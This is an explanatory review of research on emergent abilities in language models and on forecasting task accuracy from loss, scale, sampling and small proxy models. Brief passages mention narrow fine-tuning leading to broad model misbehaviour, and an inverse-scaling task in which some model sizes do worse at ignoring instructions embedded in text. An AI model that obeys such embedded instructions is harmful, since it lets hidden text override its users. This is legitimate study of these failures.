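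Instruction-tuned models can solve many tasks without examples, which looks like a counterexample. Lu and colleagues reply that these models were trained on a large set of tasks phrased as instructions. This training teaches a model to respond to a request as it would to a set of examples, so they suspect that the models still use in-context learning when the prompt contains no examples.

"Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" counts an ability as emergent only if a model shows it without examples in the prompt and without instruction tuning, because success on a task is unsurprising after training on it. If a developer trains a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a high score on that task doesn't show that the model can reason about anything else.

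Wei and colleagues count an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, however the tester draws it out. The condition that Lu and colleagues add is closer to "not trained for", one of the four properties that people mix together under the word "emergent". Even if Lu and colleagues are right about that property, every curve in the catalogue would be just as steep and just as hard to predict.

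### The experiments

The team tested 18 models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters, from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. They used 22 tasks, including 14 that earlier work had called emergent, and ran more than 1,000 experiments. They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with instruction-tuned ones, and prompted both with and without examples. Only the base models prompted without examples had no help from either instruction tuning or examples. The scoring was fairly lenient, since it accepted correct answers in unexpected wording.

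Without either kind of help, the models did little better than guessing. Only two of the 14 tasks still showed emergence: Hindu Knowledge, a set of factual questions, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests grammar on made-up words. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues attributed the first result to memory and the second to knowledge of language, and counted neither as reasoning.

Examples in a prompt contribute very different things to different tasks. Bonial and colleagues describe a BIG-bench puzzle about five books on a shelf. The red book is to the right of the gray one, the black is to the left of the blue, the blue is to the left of the gray, and the purple is second from the right. The model must say which book is leftmost (the black one). Base models fail such puzzles without examples but can solve them with examples. Examples about other shelves show what kind of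 answer the tester wants, but they can't contain the answer for this shelf, so the model still has to work out the order. In the odd addition problem, by contrast, the examples supply the rule itself. Calling both "in-context learning" misleadingly suggests that the prompt supplies the reasoning in both.

Bonial and colleagues answer that examples point the model to relevant patterns in its training data, and that the person who chose the examples has already done the hard part. They cite experiments by Wu and colleagues (2024), who gave large models unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks, such as addition in base 9, where 5 + 7 is 13. Scores consistently dropped but stayed above chance. This is good evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns, but weaker evidence that they have no general method, since most people are also worse at adding in base 9.

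### What instruction tuning adds

Lu and colleagues' evidence about instruction tuning is that the tasks tuned models solved without examples were largely the ones base models solved with examples. But some overlap between the two sets would appear whatever the mechanism, because some tasks are easier than others.

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), three of the same researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, produced 90 instruction-tuned models from LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so that each tuned model had the same pretraining as its base. Across tasks, the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of the base models given examples in the prompt. Harder prompts, including translations into Scottish Gaelic, lowered the scores of both.

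A rank correlation can't show that tuning adds little. Suppose a base model scores 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent on four tasks and the tuned model scores 50, 65, 80 and 95. The rank correlation is perfect, but the tuned model is far better. Stronger evidence comes from six BIG-bench tasks, three of them previously labelled emergent, where no tuned model solved a task that its base model couldn't solve with examples in its prompt. This result fits the claim that this sort of tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, although six tasks and fairly small models are a narrow basis for inferring a general limit.

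Better evidence that other abilities depend on in-context learning comes from an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), which Berti and colleagues describe. They continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque, with or without 20 percent English mixed in. Both versions became almost equally good at predicting Basque text. Training without English nearly eliminated in-context learning within 2,000 steps, as measured by puzzles that used only symbols, and the model's scores on Basque multiple-choice tests never improved much. The version trained with English kept most of its in-context learning and gained eight points on those tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Training without English also changed the weights far more, so the model may have lost more than in-context learning.

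### Not understanding the request

The weakest part of the argument is its use of base models without examples as the real test of ability. A base model continues text, so given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may well go on with "Give me a recipe for cake". That output doesn't show whether the model can produce a tiramisu recipe.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether base models connect requests with suitable answers even when they don't produce those answers. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than the answer to another request 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for the instruction-tuned version.

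They then trained the model on 1,030 answers with the requests removed, so it saw no examples of a request leading to a reply. An AI judge preferred its replies to those of a normally tuned model 43.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for the untouched base model. Even three handwritten rules raised the figure to 24.4 percent. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the reply, penalised repetition, and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. They contained no knowledge of subjects such as cookery, so whatever the adjusted model knew must have come from pretraining.

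These results partly support Lu and colleagues, because they suggest that instruction tuning adds little. But they also weaken the test, because a base model that fails without tuning may still have the ability. The results don't show that the base models could have solved the logic puzzles. Telling a tiramisu recipe from tax advice only requires matching topics, and the judged answers were responses to everyday requests.

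Demanding tests hide more of what small models can do. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. In the more demanding version the model writes its answer, while in the other the tester only checks whether it gives the correct $1.50 a higher probability than the tempting $3. Similarly, the tester can measure grammar by asking the model which of two sentences is correct or, less demandingly, by comparing the probabilities it gives them. The models did worse on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training.

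A score can therefore rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure, because larger models handle the test format better, as with multiple-choice questions on MMLU. Lu and colleagues' lenient scoring would give credit for a correct answer that is oddly worded, but it can't help when a model doesn't attempt an answer.

### In-context learning also depends on scale

If Lu and colleagues are right that the catalogued emergent abilities are mostly in-context learning, a forecaster needs to know how in-context learning changes with scale. At least part of it seems to appear only in large models.

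In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated two effects that examples can have, helping a model recognise a task it already knows and teaching it something new. To test recognition, they put random labels on the examples, so a glowing film review might be marked negative. The model could tell the task was about sentiment but couldn't learn the right answers from the labels. To test learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to work out from the examples what each symbol stood for.

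Pan and colleagues ran both tests on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT (another family from Meta). Recognition barely changed with model size, and even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. But small models were poor at learning new labels and more examples hardly helped, while the largest GPT-3 and OPT models, given 16 examples, did as well with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones. Pan and colleagues call this an emergent ability of large models. They didn't try to predict the large models' scores from the small ones, so it is unclear whether the result would have surprised a forecaster.

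Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that lets a model apply an abstract rule, such as "the third item repeats the first", to symbols it hasn't seen in that pattern. In models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, some attention heads turned the symbols into something like variables, and later heads continued the pattern over those variables. These heads were largely distinct from the induction heads that do simple copying. Four GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters had no robust version of the mechanism and did badly on the task, although GPT-2's age and training data may explain this as much as its size does.

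Berti and colleagues think that Yang's circuit is better evidence of emergence, as Krakauer and colleagues define it, than any accuracy curve. So in-context learning, which Lu and colleagues use to explain emergence away, may be one of the best candidates for it.

One of the paper's authors argues that in-context learning isn't emergent, because its power rises with scale and is therefore predictable. But a developer can't use a smooth rise in a general skill to predict when a particular task will become possible. Bonial and colleagues summarise the theory as in-context learning growing stronger until it reaches "a critical point" for a given task, and they offer no way to locate that point in advance. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition, for example, rose tenfold between two models. Both had solved examples in their prompts, so their use of in-context learning doesn't explain the difference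 and wouldn't have helped anyone predict the second score from the first.

### The safety conclusion

The researchers drew a strong conclusion about safety, which their universities announced in different tones. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) described language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", though open to misuse. In it, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the study's two leaders, said that the fear of a model doing something unexpected and dangerous "is not valid" and that regulation based on existential threats would be premature. TU Darmstadt's *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024) was more cautiously worded, and quoted Iryna Gurevych, the other leader, as saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

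The experiments don't support the stronger version. They are evidence about whether a model will reason and plan unprompted. Developers also have to worry about what a model can do when prompted, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack will write instructions and supply examples. Companies have usually instruction-tuned the models they release to the public. The "misuse" that the Bath announcement sets aside therefore includes every dangerous task that a user can describe.

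The Hindu Knowledge task still showed emergence without few-shot examples or instruction tuning, but Lu and colleagues discounted it because it only required recall. This distinction between memory and reasoning is not very reassuring either, because recall is enough for some kinds of harm, such as reciting a procedure for making a toxin.

"Predictable" is the hardest word to defend, because Lu and colleagues explained the results of existing models and did not forecast those of future ones. Training can also have effects that nobody planned. When Hewitt and colleagues trained a base model only to write poems from titles, it began to follow other sorts of instructions as well. That effect was harmless, but Berti and colleagues review studies in which narrow fine-tuning led to broad misbehaviour.

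### Reasoning models and agents

The Bath announcement also included a prediction that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. As a prediction about performance, this was wrong. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, outscoring human experts. Berti and colleagues cite this result among the reasons to doubt that Lu and colleagues' findings still apply. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Many newer models also work as agents, using tools and carrying out long tasks in steps.

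Lu and colleagues tested none of these systems, and the follow-up by Bigoulaeva and colleagues used only LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Bonial and colleagues extend the argument to models that write out their reasoning, but they do so by reinterpreting existing results. One of these results comes from a test of whether a model can spot a social blunder in a story. Children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82, while the best models, versions of Flan-T5, which Google released in 2022, scored 0.4. Bonial and colleagues make no claim about agents and systems that use tools, because feedback and outside computation can change what a model can do. Tayyar Madabushi, a leader of the original study, co-wrote this paper and so no longer applies the study's argument to agents and systems that use tools.

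It is also unclear how to run the original test on a model trained by reinforcement learning. Removing that training may remove much of the ability, and by Lu and colleagues' criterion the ability would then count as trained, not emergent. A model could still be able to break into a computer network even if that ability didn't count as emergent.

Bonial and colleagues suggest a different test of their account. They would accept that the account is incomplete if a model still applied what it had learned to new problems after testers changed the context to rule out any help from patterns in its training data. Running this test properly requires knowing what the training data contained, which developers of leading models rarely publish.

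## Why is task accuracy harder to predict than loss?

A developer who wants to forecast a model's abilities usually has to forecast a test score, often accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The model only has to choose an option, so errors can't build up over a long answer. Accuracy is still much harder to extrapolate than loss, even though testers can calculate both from the same probabilities.

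### From a probability to a mark

A tester can score a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one common method, the cloze format. The tester calculates how probable each option's text is as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length because answers with more tokens tend to be less probable, and counts the option with the highest result as the model's choice. In the other common format, the prompt lists the options and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters A to D.

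Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?" and the options are carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and helium. The table gives invented results for three models, without the adjustment for length.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of carbon dioxide | −3.91 | −3.22 | −2.53 |
| Probability of carbon dioxide | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Probability of oxygen | 1% | 5% | 6% |
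| Probability of nitrogen and of helium, each | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Carbon dioxide's share of the four | 50% | 40% | 53% |
| Model's choice | carbon dioxide | oxygen | carbon dioxide |

The log-probability of the right answer, carbon dioxide, is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. The tester converts it to a probability and divides by the total probability of all four options to get carbon dioxide's share. The model scores 1 if that share is the largest, and 0 otherwise.

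The log-probability of the right answer, carbon dioxide, rises by 0.69 from each model to the next, so someone who had seen the first two models could have predicted the third's exactly. But from the small model to the medium one, carbon dioxide's probability doubles while oxygen's grows fivefold, so carbon dioxide's share falls and the medium model picks oxygen. Perhaps it has learned that plants are associated with oxygen, but not which gas they take in and which they release. A forecaster who followed only the loss on the right answer could not have foreseen this, because that loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

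### The effect of the wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much predictability is lost at each step. The study tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it calculated how closely scores tracked training compute across the models in a family.

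On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities did not change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to only about 40 percent. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

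Part of that last drop occurs because a mark can only be pass or fail. If a model family fails a question up to some size and passes it at every larger size, the rank correlation between mark and compute is at most about 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if between a quarter and three quarters of the models pass. This limit does not explain the fall from 90 to 40 percent, because a share can take any value between 0 and 1.

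In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and two of the same co-authors used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. The score doesn't help here because, although it has no cutoff, it is calculated from the shares and so still depends on oxygen's share. For the three invented models, it goes from 0.34 to 0.62 and then 0.38, so it gets worse and then recovers just as the mark does.

The probability a model assigns to the right answer is often not enough to predict whether it will answer correctly. If the model picks the most probable of four options, a right answer with 40 percent wins when the other three have 20 percent each, but loses when one of them has 50 percent. Only a probability above 50 percent guarantees a correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. The probabilities of right and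 wrong answers did tend to rise together, which offers some hope, but for any given probability of the right answer, those of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

They also argue that these swings don't average out over a benchmark. Two models with the same average share can have very different accuracies, but the total can still climb smoothly if the questions flip at different model sizes. The 2024 study measured how single questions track compute. It did not try to forecast a larger model's score from smaller ones, and its results leave open how well anyone could forecast the total.

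### How many tasks scale predictably

For whole tasks, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, as in

accuracy = a · e^(c · loss) + b

where a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, qualified. They sorted the others into five groups:

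- Inverse: scores get worse as the loss falls.
- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction along the way.
- Noisy: scores improve overall but scatter widely.
- Trendless: scores show no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: scores follow an S-shaped curve, with a steep rise that is hard to extrapolate from the flat part.

The criterion is strict because it counts a breakthrough task as a failure, even though a developer whose models had already passed the bend might forecast the rest of the curve quite well. It is also lenient, because fitting known results closely is easier than forecasting new ones correctly, so some of the 18 might have failed a test of forecasting. The models were also small, and most of the tasks dated from 2022 or earlier. Krajewski and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic and fit accuracy directly to training compute.

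### When larger models do worse

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a contest they held to find tasks on which larger language models did worse. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. They also paid people to check the answers, because improving models would score worse on a true-or-false test if its answer key were reversed. The checkers agreed with the key on at least 98 percent of the examples they saw from each winning task.

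The organisers suggest four causes. The first is that memorised text can override an instruction. When asked to repeat a sentence containing the typo "prios", larger models more often corrected it to "priors". The second is that models can imitate faulty reasoning in their training text. The third is that they can do an easier task instead of the one set. One winning entry consisted of ordinary questions with "not" inserted, so a model that ignored the word would give the opposite of the right answer. The fourth is that solved examples in the prompt can mislead. In one task, models had to judge whether a bet was worth taking, after seeing examples in which every good bet had won and every bad one had lost. The bet they had to judge had gone against the odds, so a model that judged it by its outcome got it wrong.

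Most of these trends did not hold for a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models can do only the distracting one, and large models can ignore it. Adding one solved example to the prompt turned the four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped curves. On several tasks, though, the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

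Performance can also improve with scale at first and then decline, as it did on a contest task in which the prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the text that followed. A forecaster with results only from small models could therefore get even the direction of the trend wrong, whether the early scores were rising or falling.

Newer models have the problem too. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares larger and smaller open models that handle both images and text. The larger model lost on a minority of subtasks, especially in visual perception and in spatial reasoning across several images. When the researchers retested 375 such cases with step-by-step reasoning, the result reversed in 101, but the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96. Chance may account for some of the reversals, because the researchers chose cases the larger model had already lost.

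### The same task, a different trend

The shape of a trend can depend on choices that have little to do with the model. To compare models trained on different data, researchers measure their loss on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. They used the same models and the same scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, but measured loss on different validation texts. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA when the validation text was C4, while the C4 models did better when it was code in 100 programming languages.

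A likely explanation is that models are especially good at predicting text like their own training data. RedPajama contains a lot of code, so a model trained on it reaches a low loss on code fairly early. A model trained on C4 with the same loss on code probably had to learn more about everything else, so it scores better on English tasks. When C4 is the validation text, the advantage reverses.

The test's set-up also matters. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, DataDecide. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean scaling law in the second. The first study used fewer answer options, but the two also differed in their prompts, number of solved examples and model designs, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first study found a trend and the second did not, because the second study's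 models had too narrow a range of losses. Some "trendless" tasks may only need a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues left out one task because the first study's testing software had contained a wrong answer key.

### Noise in the scores

A small test can hide a real trend. If a model answers n independent questions and gets a fraction p right, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

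standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error alongside each score. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points on a test with 5,000 questions, but 3.9 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164. If a larger model is truly 3 points better than a smaller one on a test of HumanEval's size, it still has about a 29 percent chance of scoring lower, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent. The chance is smaller if both models tend to miss the same questions, as they often do.

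Accuracy estimates are less certain when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for the grouping. Even on tests with a few thousand questions, a two-point difference between scores is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations.

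Scores also fluctuate during training, even when the questions stay the same. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the ARC Challenge scores of models with 1 billion parameters moved within a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 copies saved during training. They also used smaller models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks. Benchmarks with noisier scores near the end of training tended to have larger forecast errors (correlation 0.65). Differences between random seeds add to the uncertainty.

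Some single tasks, such as the trivia test TriviaQA, were less noisy than averages over many tasks, even though averaging is a common way to reduce noise. A selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects also separated good models from bad ones more clearly, relative to the noise, than the full exam did.

### Lower loss without better results

In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) found a gap between loss and usefulness in a controlled experiment. They trained models to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings of symbols, and the loss fell steadily with more parameters, data or training compute. They then used the models to predict properties of molecules in 36 tasks, either by fine-tuning the whole model or by training a linear predictor on its internal representations.

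Larger models generally did better. More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, after which it helped less or made results worse. Longer training helped least. The fine-tuned models stopped improving before the end of the first pass through the data, and the linear predictors tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, the linear predictor did worse when loss was lower.

These models were tiny, with at most 204 million parameters, and the experiments on data and training length used only one model size, about 5 million parameters. Two thirds of the tasks came from quantum chemistry, so the 36 tasks are not independent cases. The models also needed extra training for each task, whereas a large language model can often attempt a task from a prompt. The result is a clear counterexample to the idea that lower loss always helps, but it is weak evidence about how often that idea fails for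 large language models.

### What a better loss forecast would fix

Even if we knew a language model's future loss exactly, we would still make errors in predicting its task accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used S-shaped formulas to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from each model's true average loss. The formulas were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, and their error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar ones. A small neural network had an average error of 1.99 points without using the future loss. Its inputs were the losses on individual tokens and the accuracies from the first fifth of the training run. Another version used only those early accuracies and still beat the formulas on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The average loss evidently leaves out a lot that matters for a particular task.

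The gap is wider among recent models trained in different ways. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The models' ranking by loss on web text correlated only weakly with their ranking by accuracy, at 0.36 on average. Because the models came from six families and differed in their further training, the result provides little evidence about forecasting within one family, but it does show that the problem isn't limited to old benchmarks.

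Some of the disorder may come from poorly tuned small-scale experiments. Lourie and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law for loss, but with 256 they got an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A small model's poor score may therefore reflect badly chosen settings as much as its size. Better tuning would give forecasters cleaner data, but the study didn't test whether it also makes accuracy on individual tasks easier to predict.

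## Can progress be measured before accuracy moves?

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at chance. In 2024, for example, Snell and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04 percent of the problems, and the one with 70 billion solved 0.16 percent. Nobody could tell from those scores whether models would start to succeed at 100 billion parameters, at a trillion or never.

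Researchers have tried two main approaches. One is to find a finer measure that changes while accuracy is still flat. The other is to train small models on the task itself, see how much sooner they begin to succeed, and use that to estimate the point at which models without this training would.

### Sampling until something works

If one model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and another never does, a test that allows a single attempt will almost certainly score both at zero. Adding questions would help, but people would have to write them. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that instead samples answers to the same question until r of them pass an automatic check. The tester chooses r in advance, usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

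Suppose the true success rate is 1 in 10,000 and testing stops at the second correct answer (r = 2). If that answer comes on attempt 18,500, the estimate is 2/18,500, or 1.08 in 10,000. A tester who stopped after 100 attempts would have had a 99 percent chance of seeing no correct answers.

The estimate for a single question is rough. Nine times out of ten, the second success comes between attempts 3,600 and 47,400, which gives estimates from 5.6 down to 0.4 in 10,000. The formula also overestimates on average, by a factor of about two for rare successes when r is 2, because finishing early raises the estimate more than finishing late lowers it. Averaging over many questions reduces the scatter but not this bias, though using (r − 1)/(K − 1) would remove it. The resolution is infinite in theory but limited in practice, because Hu and colleagues stopped at about 100,000 attempts, and a model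 that succeeds once in a million attempts would still have a 90 percent chance of scoring zero.

To turn these small rates into a forecast, they assume that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives

success rate = e^(−c · N^−α)

where c and α are fitted constants. OpenAI used a similar formula to forecast GPT-4's coding results. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

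ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α · ln N

Here is an invented example with α equal to 0.5, so that each fourfold increase in size halves the middle column.

| Parameters | −ln(success rate) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 0.4 billion | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1.6 billion | 2.30 | 10% |
| 6.4 billion | 1.15 | 32% |

Someone who had measured only the first two models could forecast the other two, even though an ordinary 50-question test would more likely than not have given both of the first two a score of zero. Errors in the estimates also change the forecast fairly little because of the double logarithm. If the first estimate were double the true value, the forecast for the largest model would be 26 percent instead of 32 percent.

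Hu and colleagues tested the method on two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one trained on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of the largest. They did this with a single curve for the whole test and again with a separate curve for each question, since models improve on easy questions earlier than on hard ones. In Date Understanding, the model has to work out dates, and in Emoji Movie, it has to name a film from a row of emojis.

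| Task and training text | Actual | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's best-known result is the first forecast in the last column, which missed the true value by 0.05 percent. The other three in that column missed by between 2 and 19 percent, so the first was partly luck. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one down and, since its training data grew in proportion, took about 2.6 times the compute to train. The largest model still failed at least 94 percent of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that the line holds through the steep part of the curve.

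Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-bench tasks in which the prompt's examples follow deliberately odd patterns. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula predicts, so extending the line from the smallest models would have underestimated the larger ones. Underestimating is the more dangerous error if the task is harmful. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded.

The usual explanation, that the task takes several steps, can't account for the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, the combined success rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a model may contain two internal methods for the task, and that the one that improves faster with size eventually takes over. A curve based on this idea fits the data better, but they did not look inside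 the models for the two methods.

### What a small success rate leaves out

PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses hide any small improvement. Even for Emoji Movie, Hu and colleagues had to drop films whose titles are common words, such as "it", because a model could produce them by chance.

It also needs a reliable way to check answers. They suggest that an AI judge could decide what passes when a task has no fixed answer. But if the judge accepts one in every 1,000 bad answers, a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 will look like about 11 in 10,000, and about 10 of those 11 apparent successes will be mistakes.

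Early signs of success may also be poor predictors of later progress. In Howe's 30 training runs, the models got slightly better at copying before they fully acquired the ability, but this early improvement had almost no correlation with when they acquired it (rank correlation −0.03).

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, found a similar problem with individual questions. Duan compared two base models with 1.5 billion parameters and 18 versions of them that had received further training, mostly reinforcement learning, on competition maths problems that the base models solved less than about 10 percent of the time. Different training runs on the same base model largely agreed on which problems improved, so there was something to predict. Yet the base model's success rate had a rank correlation with the gains of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. The best predictor or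 combination of predictors available before training explained 30 and 24 percent of the predictable variation. A model that occasionally solves a problem is therefore not necessarily about to solve it reliably. However, these gains came from further training and not from scale, and a forecast for a whole test can be good even if the forecasts for single questions are poor.

### The probability of a reference answer

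Sampling takes a lot of compute. It takes less to calculate the probability that the model assigns to an existing correct answer. This requires one pass through the text and works just as well for a probability of one in a billion. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses this method for maths, trivia and programming tests on which small models' accuracy is close to zero. The score is the loss per byte of the answer, which corrects for differences between tokenizers. The scores of models trained in different ways all fell on one curve when plotted against general validation loss.

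The probability a model gives to a reference answer can be a misleading measure of progress, because most problems have more than one right answer. Suppose the task is to write code that doubles a number, and the reference answer is "x + x". A small model gives "x + x" a probability of 0.02 percent and the equally correct "2 * x" 0.03 percent. A larger model gives them 0.01 percent and 5 percent. The chance of a correct answer has risen about a hundredfold, while the probability of the reference answer has halved.

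In practice, the measure does better than this example suggests. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They wanted to predict pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On GSM8K, the formula linking the reference solutions' probability to pass-at-k had nearly the same constants whether they fitted it to all the models or only to those trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. The constants in a formula based on compute stabilized only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target model's compute.

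There are reasons to be cautious about using the reference formula to forecast far ahead. On MATH, one of its constants was stable over only about a hundredfold range. Its forecasts were also no more accurate overall than those based on compute. The formula only converts a probability into a success rate, so a forecaster still has to predict the probability the larger model will give the reference solution. Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why one solution is such a good guide when many others are valid.

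It matters a great deal how the reference answer is written. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, compared a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 13 billion after equal amounts of training data, on six reasoning benchmarks. They checked how well various measures of the small model tracked the accuracy of the large one:

| Measure of the small model | Variation explained | Average error (points) |
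|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 3.7 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 49% | 5.2 |
| Loss on a frontier model's written reasoning | 87% | 1.5 |
| The same, weighted by the frontier model's confidence | 87% | 1.4 |

Koh and colleagues present the weighted version, rBridge, as their method, but nearly all the improvement comes from replacing the reference answers. They argue that terse or oddly formatted answers are so unlike the small model's training text that its loss on them is mostly noise, while continuous reasoning is closer to ordinary prose.

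Fitting the curve requires the 13-billion-parameter model's scores, so this method doesn't forecast a first success. It is useful for comparing training data. After fitting the curve on one body of text, a developer can train only a small model on another and estimate what a large one would score. In one such test, with a 7-billion-parameter target, the method predicted 8.2 percent on GSM8K (the real score was 8.3) but 54.3 percent on CommonsenseQA, where the real score was 44.6.

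### Moving the point of emergence

Snell and colleagues, who tested LLaMA 2 on APPS, took the other route. They describe accuracy on a task with a hinge-shaped curve:

accuracy = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss, B is the chance level, E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and A is the slope of that rise. Fine-tuning a model on examples of the task raised E, so that weaker models began to beat chance. More examples raised it further. The shift was the same for models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters with the same pretraining loss.

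The size of the shift followed a formula that they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. The forecast comes from setting D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt, treating the prompt as a very small fine-tuning set.

For instance, suppose that k is 0.1, α is 1 and C is 1.7, with logarithms to base ten. The hinge is then at a loss of 2.1 with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.0 with 1,000, and 1.9 with 100. The law puts the hinge at 1.8 for a prompt with ten examples. A developer whose best model had a loss of 1.85 could observe the first three hinges and calculate the fourth, even though all of the developer's models would still perform at chance when prompted.

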